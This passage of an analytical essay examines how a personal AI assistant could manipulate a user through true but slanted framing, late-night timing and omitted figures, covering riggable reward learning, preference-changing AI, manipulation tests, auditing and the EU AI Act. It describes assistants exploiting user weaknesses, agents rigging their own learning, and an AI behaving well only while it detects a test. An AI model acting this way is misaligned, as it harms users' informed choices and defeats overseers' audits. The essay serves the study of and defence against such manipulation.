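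Someone also has to choose the default that applies when a person doesn't answer. Goldin and Reck imagine a company that lets customers decide whether it can use their data for advertising. 40 percent allow it when they have to opt in, and 65 percent allow it when they have to opt out. Both policies let customers choose, but the results suggest opposite conclusions about what most customers want.

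Researchers sometimes choose a question because its wording is likely to steer the answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) is a study of how to train AI on people's comparisons. The researchers wanted people to compare two paths in the way that one of two theories assumed. They ranked candidate questions by how strongly each was likely to guide people's preferences, and chose two by vote: "Which path reflects better decision-making?" and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" Either question would look reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

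An assistant that can predict Mara's answer to each wording can't excuse itself by saying it only asked. It does have to choose some wording, though, and that choice alone isn't exploitation. If it tossed a coin to choose between citing the 8 successes and citing the 2 failures, it wouldn't be taking advantage of her. But her savings would then depend on the coin toss, and her answer would tell the assistant only how the coin landed. Her answer can therefore be just as worthless as evidence when the wording is chosen innocently as when it is chosen to manipulate her. The assistant did nothing wrong by asking, but it shouldn't then move the 20,000 euros as though Mara had decided.

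People might also learn to ignore the wording. Leong (2018) reports an experiment in which speakers and listeners had competing interests. Speakers stopped choosing frames that reflected their reference points, and listeners stopped drawing different conclusions from different frames. That is encouraging, but to do what the listeners did, Mara would have to know that her assistant's interests competed with hers.

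### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns what its goal should be while already pursuing it. In the paper's example, a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1, so the child would score more if the parent said "banker".

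Suppose a child will take up whichever career a parent recommends. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the goal it expects to end up with, averaged over all the answers it might get.

If each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks. But when the parents disagree, the career still depends on which one the child asked. Armstrong and colleagues call a process uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not alter. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree. Every uninfluenceable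 process is also unriggable, but the reverse holds only if the set of possible worlds is large enough.

They simulated this choice with an agent on a small grid with both parents, some money and a stethoscope. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, then walked back for the money. When both were certain to say "doctor", it avoided them and took the money, because its rules gave banking half the weight until it asked. It expected a score of 4.9 but scored −0.1 when judged as a doctor.

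An assistant that collects Mara's yes at half past ten resembles the agent that visited the mother, because it can already predict her answer and only needs her to give it. If the assistant's rule is that a yes means she wants the move, it will conclude that she wants it 94 times in 100 after the loaded question and 50 times in 100 after the ordinary one. The rule is therefore riggable, since the assistant can make that conclusion more likely by choosing the loaded question.

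If the assistant uses Bayes' rule instead, it can't rig its own beliefs by asking a loaded question. After the loaded question, its belief has a 94 percent chance of ending at about 52 percent and a 6 percent chance of ending at about 17 percent, which averages 50. After the ordinary question, its belief is equally likely to end at 80 or 20 percent, which also averages 50. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the work, calls this conservation of expected evidence. If the assistant discounts each yes according to how strongly the question's wording encouraged it, asking loaded questions doesn't give it false confidence.

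That rule is useful but has two weaknesses. The assistant would need to know figures like the 98 and the 90, and nobody can directly observe what Mara would endorse on reflection. The rule also governs only what the assistant believes, so if the company rewards completed transfers, the assistant still gets more reward from 94 yeses than from 50. A commenter on the post makes a related objection with an agent whose fixed goal is to make its teacher smile. Because the goal can't change, the agent has nothing to rig, but it still has a reason to drug the teacher.

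### When the assistant changes what she wants

So far the example has assumed that what Mara would endorse is fixed, and that the assistant can measure it well or badly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and lets the AI change the person's preferences.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and would rate the first round at −100, but seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rated every later round at +100. Over three rounds the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him.

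It is hard to say whose ratings the AI should use instead. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found a flaw in each. Counting only Bob's final opinion gives the AI even more freedom to change him. The AI could count only his initial opinion, but then it may hold him to views he would have outgrown, like a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging the unhealthy habits of thought its patient arrived with. They also considered allowing only behaviour that every possible version of the person would find at least as good as having no AI, but in Bob's case this would rule out any action.

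Limiting how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. An AI that plans only one step ahead can't carry out a manipulation that takes months, but it may still choose clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later.

Suppose Mara's assistant spends a year making soothing remarks about risk. She might then say yes to the fund at any hour, however the question is worded. Her view would be settled, but the assistant would have put it there, and no improvement in how it asks could reveal that. A dated record of what she used to say about risk would show that she had changed, but not that anyone had wronged her, because she may have learned something about investing. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob, whose case can look quite different when the same numbers are given another story.

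### Questions chosen for what they reveal

An assistant could also use its user model to pick more informative questions. Information is usually measured in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. In Mara's example, her answer to the ordinary question provides about 0.28 bits on average, and her answer to the loaded one provides about 0.02. An assistant selecting for information would therefore ask the ordinary question.

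Robotics researchers already choose questions this way. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) had a robot look for questions whose answers it couldn't predict but the person could easily give. In simulations and a user study, this made the questions easier and the robot's learning faster. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) targeted questions at what the robot hadn't yet learned and explained to people what to pay attention to when answering. In simulation, the targeting beat a standard method by up to 30.8 percent when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each helped the robot infer what people wanted.

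The explanations carry some risk for Mara, because telling her what to pay attention to is itself a kind of framing. An assistant with a stake in the fund could direct her attention to the fees.

### Asking the question both ways

Another remedy is to ask Mara about the 8 successes on one day and the 2 failures on another, then tell her if her answers disagree. Goldin and Reck count a choice as a preference only if the person would make it under both frames. In their data-sharing example, 40 percent of customers share their data even when they have to opt in, and 35 percent refuse even when they have to opt out. The other 25 percent follow the default. Of the 75 percent who choose consistently, 53 percent want to share (40 / 75). This calculation assumes that nobody chooses against the default because it is the default, and it doesn't show what the other 25 percent want.

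Asking both ways doesn't recover all the evidence lost to loaded wording. Suppose the assistant also has a wording that pushes Mara equally hard towards no. She says yes to it 10 percent of the time if she would endorse the move and 2 percent of the time if she wouldn't, and whenever she says yes to it, she would also say yes to the wording that pushes towards yes. Out of 100 decisions, she gives two yeses in 6, two noes in 6 and opposite answers in 88. Two yeses raise the chance that she would endorse the move to 83 percent, but opposite answers leave it at 50. Asking both ways therefore usually shows the assistant only that it has learned nothing, which is still much better than believing it has her consent. With milder wordings, fewer of her answers would conflict.

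The assistant should treat opposite answers as a sign that Mara has no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues make a similar argument about people who rate AI responses for training in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). They suggest that genuine preferences tend to last, stay the same when the question is put in equivalent words, predict what people do and fit with their related attitudes. Other answers come from people who have no opinion but want to be cooperative, or who form a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. That doesn't prove the remaining raters were right, but it shows that unsettled answers can change the result.

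Mara may still care about the decision. She might want both growth and safety but never have weighed them against each other. The assistant should leave the money where it is rather than act on her latest answer, tell her that her answer changed with the wording, and ask what she wants the money for. It should also offer "I don't know" as an answer, since adding that option to surveys can change the results dramatically.

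If Sher and McKenzie are right about what frames convey, Mara may have taken the two wordings as different recommendations and sensibly followed each. We should rule out this innocent explanation first. The assistant can make it less likely by telling her that both sentences describe the same record and that neither is advice.

The main drawback is that asking twice takes Mara's time and patience. She may also remember her first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. Even if her answers match, both may be wrong for the same reason, especially if the assistant asks both questions at half past ten. A less demanding version shows her both figures at once, as *Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024) suggests for recruitment software, which could show recruiters two frames for each candidate. But Mara would then give only one answer, so the assistant couldn't see whether it depended on the wording.

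### Taking the wording out of the assistant's hands

The assistant could instead commit to its wording before it predicts her answer. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a forum bot that earns a reward for admitting users who know a password. If the bot can only ask for the password, it learns who knows it. If it can send any message, it can earn more by telling everyone the password and then letting them in.

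A fixed question may still be slanted, but nobody has slanted it to fit Mara. If thousands of people answer the same question, researchers can also measure how much it sways their answers. But a fixed question can't adapt to her, even when she would be glad if it did. The company would also have to fix the hour and the occasions on which the assistant must ask, or the assistant could behave like the agent that avoided both parents. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so the company would have to settle a great deal in advance.

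Mara could also choose the time and form herself. She might ask for all ten results over breakfast, and for a day to think before she answers. She could describe what she wants in her own words, which would remove one reason for even an assistant with no stake in the fund to alter what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that a fully cooperative AI may have this reason because a person's reaction reveals her preferences, and that the reason disappears if she can communicate them to it directly.

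This gives her back control over the things that could steer her, but only the ones she knows about. If the assistant hasn't told her what it knows about her evenings, she may pick 10 p.m. because the house is quiet.

Finally, someone else could word the question, as the Electoral Commission did for the government: a human adviser, or a separate AI that can't see Mara's user model and earns nothing from the fund. A writer who doesn't know her weaknesses can't deliberately exploit them. But he also won't know about her mother unless she tells him, and she may have to pay him and wait. The assistant also mustn't choose the writer. If it can predict how each one would word the question, it can pick the one most likely to get the answer it wants, like the child deciding which parent to ask.

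## Which tests can tell help from exploitation?

In the five versions of Mara's case, we know why the assistant chose its words. Mara herself would see only a question about a fund. To find out whether the assistant helped or exploited her, she or someone acting for her needs a test that works without knowing its reasons in advance. Three tests are worth comparing:

- The disclosure test: an influence passes if it would still work, and the person would accept it, after she learned about it and about the trait it relies on.
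- The endorsement test: a statement passes if it doesn't tend to move her away from the choice she would endorse with full information and enough time.
- The substitution test: a system passes if it would not have used a false or opposite framing had that worked better.

In all five versions, the assistant tells Mara only true things. Depending on the version, it cites the 8 successes to earn a commission, tells her a fact relevant to her worry about her mother, gives her every figure but asks late at night, leaves out the size of the losses, or slants its wording to correct her bias.

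### Telling Mara about the influence

Using the fact about her mother easily passes the disclosure test. If the assistant said it was mentioning the withdrawal rules because it knew she was worried, Mara would probably thank it. The assistant with a commission could hardly tell her that it chose the 8 successes to make her 30 percentage points more likely to buy. The one that left out the size of the losses can't fully describe what it did without telling her how large they were.

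The late question is harder to judge, because if the assistant explains at half past ten why it asked then, the same weakness may also lead her to accept the explanation. Her acceptance should count only if she gives it when the weakness isn't affecting her, for example at breakfast.

Whether an influence still works after disclosure is a poor guide anyway. Good reasons keep working when people know about them, but so do appeals to weaknesses that knowledge doesn't cure, such as Mara's fear of losses, so an assistant could pass this half of the test by relying on those weaknesses. Some harmless influences also stop working once they are explained. If a nurse told you a joke to distract you from an injection, explaining why would spoil it, but you would hardly object to the joke. It matters more whether the person would accept the influence.

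Only Mara can say whether she accepts the silent correction of her bias, but an AI that can predict her answer has an excuse for not asking. Suppose it says nothing because it is 90 percent sure she would accept. If it treats 100 such users this way, about 10 of them would have objected but never had the chance. The company can prevent this by requiring the assistant to tell users instead of predicting their answers. But the assistant still has to choose the wording, and it could describe the same record as "you're most decisive in the evening" or "you agree to almost anything after 10 p.m."

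### What warnings achieve in experiments

In three studies by Carrella and colleagues, warnings had little effect. In each study, between 432 and 669 people who had scored high or low on openness to experience, a personality trait, rated real political ads from Facebook. Each person saw five ads that didn't match their score and ten that did, and a pop-up covered five of the matching ads until they closed it. In the second and third studies, the pop-up began, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you."

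On a five-point scale of persuasiveness, the matching ads scored between 0.15 and 0.22 points higher than the others. The pop-up warning lowered their scores by 0.03, 0.03 and 0.06 points in the three studies, and only the last drop was statistically significant. Carrella and colleagues consider all three drops practically equivalent to zero because the estimates and their margins of error lie within 0.126 points of zero. That standard is generous, since 0.126 points is more than half of the matching ads' advantage. In the third study, the pop-up may have removed over a third of that advantage (0.063 / 0.171 ≈ 37 percent). The results show that such a warning doesn't eliminate the advantage but may reduce it somewhat.

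The pop-up told people an ad suited them without saying which trait it suited. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some people may have taken this as confirmation that the ad was right for them. The studies also relied on people's own ratings of how persuasive the ads were, so they don't show whether the warnings changed anyone's vote.

Learning how they score on the targeted trait can help people spot targeting. Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people’s ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, asked British women whether each of ten beauty advertisements was aimed at their personality type. Five targeted extraverts, with slogans such as "Love the spotlight", and five targeted introverts. Some of the women had first answered eight questions about their own extraversion and seen how they compared with other people. They judged 90 percent of the ads correctly,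 while women who had done the same for an unrelated trait got 64 percent right.

In a second experiment, women who answered the questions but got no feedback were right 83 percent of the time. Those who only read a description of extraversion were right 72 percent of the time, about the same as the 70 percent for women who read about an unrelated trait. So women did better after thinking about themselves, but not after reading a general explanation of the trait. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues draw a wider lesson from this about "nominal transparency", their term for a platform making information available whether or not anyone can use it.

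However, they measured whether women could spot a targeted ad, not whether spotting it made them less likely to buy. A questionnaire would also do little to reveal a blind spot. If someone asked Mara whether she agrees to too much late at night, she would say no. She would need to see a record of how she had answered requests to learn otherwise.

The strongest evidence for disclosure comes from Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on topics like managing money, while the chatbot secretly pushed them towards a harmful belief. For 238 of them, an interface called DISARM warned after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also labelled manipulative replies, and users could click on a labelled reply to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

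On a scale from 0 to 100, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without these disclosures and 3.3 points with them. But even with disclosures, 40.5 percent of users' messages showed no resistance, and only 4.6 percent challenged the chatbot's motives. Users who sent a larger share of unresisting messages tended to move further towards its aim (a correlation of 0.28), though this doesn't show that pushing back would have protected them. A disclosure may therefore not be enough to make Mara push back, and if she keeps chatting, the assistant shouldn't treat that as consent.

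But every chatbot in this experiment had a harmful aim, so people could do well just by distrusting everything it told them. The experiment doesn't show whether disclosure helps people distinguish good advice from bad. Researchers could test this by adding the same kinds of labels to a chatbot with a helpful aim and seeing whether people still took its advice. That would be closer to Mara's situation, because her assistant might use the same words to help her or to earn a commission.

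DISARM's disclosures may have worked better than the pop-ups because they revealed that the chatbot was working against the user, while the pop-ups disclosed only that an ad suited the reader. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure, and neither told people about their own weaknesses. If the pattern holds, though, Mara's assistant might protect her more by admitting that it earns a commission than by telling her about her evenings.

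### Telling someone her weakness is also an influence

Telling users about their weaknesses can itself steer their choices. If the assistant truthfully tells Mara that she gives losses too much weight, she may distrust her reluctance and buy the fund. If it tells her that she is too agreeable at night, she may put off the decision. An assistant trying to sell the fund could disclose the first weakness and withhold the second, and everything it told her would still seem honest.

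The diagnosis may also be wrong, and someone who has come to doubt her judgement may be easier to lead. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which disclosing a bias made people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

These are good reasons to be careful about how an assistant discloses a weakness, but they don't justify keeping it secret. If the assistant already uses what it knows about Mara's evenings, saying nothing also influences her and leaves her no way to object. The company could reduce the danger by deciding in advance which facts must be disclosed, so that the assistant can't pick whichever weakness helps the sale. The assistant could also show her how often she says yes at night and in the morning, and let her decide what that means.

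Mara could also look at what the assistant has inferred about her before it asks her anything. In 2024, Chen and colleagues showed users a chatbot's internal model of them. A similar display could let Mara see these inferences, but she would still need to know whether the assistant was using them in tonight's question.

Another approach is to give the assistant less to learn from. Dash and colleagues propose Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what ChatGPT might store after a message, warns the user about sensitive inferences and suggests a different wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o rated 94.4 percent of the rewordings from one version of the tool, and all of those from another, as revealing less about the user than the originals. Two of the researchers reached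 similar conclusions and found that most rewordings still got useful answers. The study didn't test whether people would use the tool or whether it would make them harder to manipulate.

Attribution Shield can't hide how Mara behaves. The times when she says yes reveal her weakness, however carefully she words her messages. Attribution Shield could also remove information that helps her, because an assistant that doesn't know she is worried about her mother has no reason to bring up the withdrawal rules.

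### What Mara would endorse on reflection

*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) proposes a version of the endorsement test in which a statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move a person's behaviour further from what she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. She is in these conditions if she has been presented with all the available information relevant to the choice and has had enough time to deliberate, given the choice's difficulty.

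The conditions are semi-ideal because Tarsney doesn't assume that Mara reasons well or draws the right conclusions. He wants researchers to be able to put people in something close to these conditions and see what they decide. The well-informed Mara also has to judge what would be right for the actual Mara, who knows less. Having read the prospectus herself, she might still say that the actual Mara should read it before buying.

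Tarsney defines deception the same way as manipulation, but for beliefs instead of choices. Suppose Mara thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the fund will beat a savings account, and would say 60 percent after studying everything. An assistant that moves her to 70 percent has brought her closer to her informed view, from 20 points away to 10. One that moves her to 90 percent has left her 30 points away, so it has deceived her, even though it pushed her in the right direction. Tarsney counts a statement as manipulative if it leads her to choose an option that she would consider worse, under semi-ideal conditions, than the one she would have chosen without it.

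He judges statements by their effects because people disagree about whether AI systems have intentions, and even if they do, a particular intention would be hard to identify. More importantly, an AI that can talk people into buying a harmful product is dangerous whatever is going on inside it.

Tarsney also thinks AI should meet a stricter standard than people do. We tolerate an advertiser who mentions his car's safety award and omits a rival's better one, partly because we expect it and partly because people are roughly equal in their ability to outwit each other. AI systems may be better at it than we are. This is a good reply to Cohen's point that people innocently wait for the right moment to ask a favour, because a child who hopes to catch his father in a good mood lacks the record an AI might have of every request his father has ever granted.

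The endorsement test works well when an assistant withholds information. If Mara saw that the fund did 400 euros worse than savings on average, she would probably reject it, so the assistant manipulated her by hiding this. Telling her a fact relevant to her mother's care passes the test unless it makes her worry more than she would if she knew everything.

But the late question and the commission-seeking frame pass Tarsney's test whenever Mara would endorse buying the fund. The assistant could have sold her a bad fund in the same way, and it passes only because this one happened to suit her. Tarsney can reply that she made a choice she would endorse, which is what he cares about. That is a reasonable way to measure harm, but it misses the wrong of treating her answer as something to extract from her.

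Tarsney thinks an AI shouldn't mislead people for their own good, for instance by exaggerating the benefits of exercise. If this were allowed, developers or regulators would have to decide what is good for us and which beliefs are rational. His definition avoids this by using the person's own informed view as the standard.

However, the definition doesn't rule out secretly steering Mara towards something she would endorse, so the silent correction could pass. The definition protects her from other people's values, but not from someone who predicts her own values and acts on them without asking. Tarsney could fix this by also asking whether the well-informed Mara would endorse how the assistant influenced her, which would bring his test close to the disclosure test.

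### Should Mara see her own file?

Tarsney uses "available" information to mean information available to humanity as a whole, such as records on the public internet. That includes the fund's results but not what the assistant knows about Mara.

This omission can change the verdict in the silent correction case. Suppose Mara studies all the public information for a week and still counts losses double. She would reject the fund, so by this test an assistant that talked her into buying it manipulated her. But if she also sees a record of how she has reacted to past losses, decides that she has been too cautious and would buy the fund, the same statement from the assistant passes.

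The late question raises another problem because Tarsney requires enough time for deliberation but doesn't specify the time of day. Mara could study the fund every night for a week, always after 10 p.m., and be just as ready to agree at the end as she was at the start. Without the assistant's record, she would have no particular reason to decide in the morning.

The best argument for leaving her file out is that it may be wrong. It also contains judgements such as "Mara overrates losses", the kind of controversial claim about rationality that Tarsney wants to keep out of his test. But she could see the evidence without the judgements. Tarsney describes available information mainly as records and doesn't assume that people draw the right conclusions from them, so a list of her past answers would fit his description well.

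So the information should include any records about Mara that the assistant can draw on, although only she needs to see them. Otherwise, the test would compare her actual choice with the one she would make if she had read everything about the fund but still didn't know what the assistant knows about her.

### Checking the test at scale

Tarsney would apply his test directly by comparing what people choose without the AI, what they choose after hearing from it, and what they endorse in conditions as close to semi-ideal as researchers can manage. He concedes that this is "not remotely realistic" at scale. Evaluating one model would take thousands of hours of work, and companies can cheaply make many variants of it. Personal assistants make this harder, because Mara's assistant may treat her differently from everyone else.

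As in the persuasion experiments, an average can also hide a few badly affected people. If an assistant moves 98 users 2 points closer to choices they would endorse, and 2 susceptible users 50 points further away, the average change is about 1 point closer ((98 × 2 − 2 × 50) / 100 = 0.96), so the assistant would pass. Researchers would therefore have to look separately at the users an assistant could most easily exploit.

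Tarsney also discusses a method that takes less work, which Owain Evans and colleagues proposed in 2021. The user asks the AI whether she would change her mind if she researched the question for a day. Tarsney thinks this is useful but not enough. People may not think to ask, and Mara is especially unlikely to at half past ten. A capable AI could also discourage people from asking or find a misleading answer.

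Tarsney prefers defensive systems, which are separate AIs that check statements and add useful context. If a user is told that the fund beat savings in 8 of 10 periods, a defensive system might add that it fell 4,000 euros behind in each of the other 2. Researchers could train such a system on the results of careful human inquiry, which would be expensive but needed only once for each generation of AI. Tarsney would also require AI-generated content to carry a record of the model and prompt that produced it, which might reveal an instruction to sell the fund.

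He argues that misleading people may be harder than correcting them because it often requires keeping falsehoods consistent. That should help defensive systems, but recognising manipulation in a text can be difficult. Smith and colleagues built DISARM on the manipulative chatbot's own plan for each reply, which a company with something to hide wouldn't share. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. Adding missing facts may be easier than naming tactics, but a system that reads only the text couldn't detect exploitation that depends on timing, such as sending a complete set of figures at half past ten.

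A company could apply the endorsement test to a small random sample of users' large decisions. It might show each user everything relevant, including their own records, and give them a week to reverse the decision at no cost. If people reverse 5 percent of decisions after an ordinary question and 30 percent after the assistant's own wording, that wording is probably causing decisions they don't endorse. Some people would stick with a bad decision out of inertia, so the company would need to treat the reversal rate as a minimum estimate of bad decisions.

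A sample like this also avoids relying on the AI's prediction of what people would endorse. Otherwise, an assistant could predict that Mara would endorse the fund and use that prediction to justify any method of selling it. But the sample wouldn't reveal that an assistant had spent a year making soothing remarks about risk, because those remarks might have led Mara to endorse the fund even under semi-ideal conditions.

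### Changing the user and the fund

The substitution test is closely related to Klenk's view that manipulators don't care whether their methods reveal reasons. The half of the test about false framings is weak, because an assistant with a strict rule against lying would pass it in all five versions, however well a falsehood would work.

The half about opposite framings is better, but a helpful assistant can also fail it. The assistant with a commission would have cited the 2 failures if doing so had been more likely to sell the fund. The one correcting Mara's bias would also have cited them if she had given gains too much weight. A good teacher also changes his explanation when his students make the opposite mistake. The difference that matters is the result each of them was trying to get.

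An auditor can test by experiment whether an AI is helping or exploiting its user. She could run copies of the assistant with a good fund and a bad one, and with two simulated users, one more likely to buy after hearing about successes and the other after hearing about failures.

- An assistant that chooses whichever figure gets a yes, for both users and both funds, is trying to sell.
- An assistant that chooses the figure most likely to get a yes for the good fund and a no for the bad one is trying to correct the user's judgement.
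- An assistant that uses the same words for both users, and changes them only when the fund changes, isn't using their sensitivity to wording at all.

The auditor can test the late question in a similar way, by changing the file so that Mara seems most agreeable at 8 a.m. If the assistant starts asking at 8, it is timing the question to her weakness. To test the missing figures, the auditor can make the gains much larger than the losses and see whether the assistant now mentions both.

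The substitution test doesn't require a view about whether an AI has intentions. You can find out whether a heater responds to the temperature or the time of day by changing each in turn, without supposing that it wants anything. The test can therefore distinguish the seller from the corrector while avoiding most of Tarsney's difficulties with mental states.

The substitution test can still give a false alarm about exploitation. If the assistant mentions the withdrawal rules only when it earns a commission on a rival product, it fails the test, even though Mara needed to know the rules. The failure is a reason to distrust the assistant, but it doesn't prove that the assistant exploited her by mentioning them.

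An AI that recognised the experiment could behave well until it was over. Tarsney suggests telling AI agents little about who is monitoring them, and running them through thousands of simulated scenarios with their memory reset after each one. To test a personal assistant, an auditor could also use a real user's file, with her permission, and change only the few entries relevant to the test. The altered file would be harder to recognise as a test than an invented person's file, though probably not impossible.

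### Using the tests together

The tests give these verdicts on the five versions:

| What the assistant does | Disclosure | Endorsement | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the 8 successes to earn a commission | Fails | Depends on the fund | Fails |
| Tells her a fact that bears on her worry about her mother | Passes | Passes, unless it exaggerates the risk | Passes, unless it would hide the fact when that paid better |
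| Gives every figure but asks at half past ten | Fails, if she considers it in the morning | Depends on the fund | Fails |
| Leaves out the size of the losses | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Slants its words to correct her bias | Depends on her | Depends on whether she would keep her caution | Passes, if it would warn her off a bad fund |

The disclosure and substitution tests work best together. If Mara wouldn't accept the influence once she knew about it, and the assistant chose it because it would work whatever the facts were, there is a strong case that the assistant exploited her. The commission-seeking frame, the late question and the missing figures all meet both conditions. The fact about her mother doesn't meet both, even if the assistant had a bad reason for mentioning it, because she would still want to know it. The silent correction doesn't either, although she may have good reason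 to complain that nobody asked her.

The endorsement test is more useful for finding harm that nobody intended. Suppose an assistant wrongly believes that Mara fears losses too much and openly offers to balance this by stressing gains. She accepts, and the assistant would have warned her if it thought a fund was bad, so it passes the other two tests. But it fails the endorsement test, because it led her to buy something she would reject if she saw all the figures and her own record. The assistant should stop stressing gains, even though it didn't exploit her.

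An AI that can predict the tests' results affects each test differently. If it looks for influences Mara would really accept, or choices she would really endorse, trying to pass will often make it behave better. But it could instead produce her acceptance through flattery, or change what she endorses. The substitution test is the best of the three at catching this, because an auditor can check whether the assistant would make the same soothing remarks about a fund that was bad for her.

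Only the company, or an auditor with access to its system, can change Mara's file and see whether the assistant changes its question. Mara can ask the assistant why it chose this hour and these words, and whether it earns anything if she agrees. She can then wait until morning to decide whether she accepts the answer.

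## What do laws and AI developers' rules forbid?

Many rules about manipulation target false claims, or weaknesses that a whole group shares, such as children's inexperience. Mara's late-night agreeableness is harder to regulate because it is particular to her, she doesn't know about it, and her assistant can exploit it while telling her only the truth. A rule has to cover all three features to protect her.

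### Whose weaknesses the AI Act protects

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Point (b) of its first paragraph resembles a narrower version of the vulnerability-exploitation account. It forbids AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but only if they materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

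According to the European Commission's February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a vulnerability can be cognitive, emotional or physical, but it must result from belonging to one of the groups listed in the Act. A "specific social or economic situation" means a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group, not a trait unique to one person. Extreme poverty counts, and temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can be lonely.

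Mara's blind spot therefore falls outside point (b). If she were 82 and her age made her less careful in the evenings, point (b) might protect her from the same question at the same hour. The list makes the rule easier to enforce, since an authority can check someone's age more easily than her habits, but it leaves out the weaknesses that only a detailed user model could reveal.

### Manipulation without a false statement

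Point (a) applies to everyone. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads the person to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and significant harm follows or is reasonably likely to follow.

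The late question isn't subliminal in the usual sense, because Mara can read it. Examples in the European Commission's guidelines include images that flash by too quickly to notice and sounds hidden under other sounds. The guidelines also mention influences that work in ways the person doesn't understand, which would include the late hour. Taken literally, though, that description would cover most framing effects.

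The term "purposefully manipulative" fits much better. The European Commission says these techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situational factors that make people easier to influence. One of its examples is an AI system that causes significant harm by tailoring highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data or exploiting their other individual vulnerabilities. Choosing half past ten because Mara agrees to things then is close to this example, and it doesn't depend on a false statement.

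Leaving out the size of the losses, as the assistant does in one version of Mara's case, could also count as deceptive, because deceptive techniques include misleading as well as false information. The guidelines take this from EU consumer law, under which accurate information can mislead if the way it is presented distorts a consumer's decision.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes point (a) as aimed at subtle manipulation that the person doesn't notice. The European Commission reads it more broadly, because the Act's introductory recitals also mention people who know about an attempt to influence them but can't resist it. The Act therefore doesn't require manipulation to be hidden. If the assistant told Mara about her evenings at half past ten and then asked her anyway, the company couldn't rely on that disclosure alone.

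The company also can't defend itself by saying that nobody meant to manipulate her. Point (a) covers systems that learn manipulative techniques on their own, for instance because those techniques were rated highly during training. Incidental manipulation is exempt, as long as the provider took suitable precautions where significant harm was reasonably likely. A company whose software moved everyone's questions to 10 p.m. because more people agreed then would find it hard to call the result incidental, since the software was searching for that effect.

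Under the guidelines, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. Mara doesn't know how the assistant might affect hers, even if she has read every figure about the fund. The guidelines also state that authorities should normally consider how the technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, but may consider a specific individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. So evidence that most people decide just as well at night wouldn't be a defence.

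### How much harm is significant?

The harm requirement is the biggest obstacle. If the fund suits Mara, the assistant probably hasn't broken Article 5, although Susser and colleagues would say that it manipulated her. The Act bans manipulation only when it leads to serious harm, so it doesn't cover the wrong of taking away someone's control over a decision when she would have liked the result.

Financial losses can count as significant harm. The European Commission recommends considering how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Over an average five-year period, the fund would leave Mara 400 euros worse off than savings would, or 2 percent of her 20,000 euros. She can also leave it within a week, so this harm probably isn't significant. In a bad period she would end up 4,000 euros behind, or 20 percent, which might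 be significant, especially if she needed the money for her mother's care.

If the assistant sold the same fund to a million people, they might lose 400 million euros between them. The number of people affected matters, but the guidelines require a significant effect on individuals in each case. An assistant that causes many people small losses could therefore comply with Article 5 while doing far more total damage than one that ruins a few people.

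The European Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because they carry the highest fines in the Act. Its guidelines aren't binding, so a court could disagree, but someone would first have to bring a case. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority, but Mara has no grounds until she learns about her evenings. The authority can also investigate on its own initiative, which is probably her better hope.

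### The average consumer and the unusual one

EU consumer law has no such harm threshold. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, it can be enough that a practice is likely to lead consumers to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. But courts usually have to judge the likely effect on an imagined "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect.

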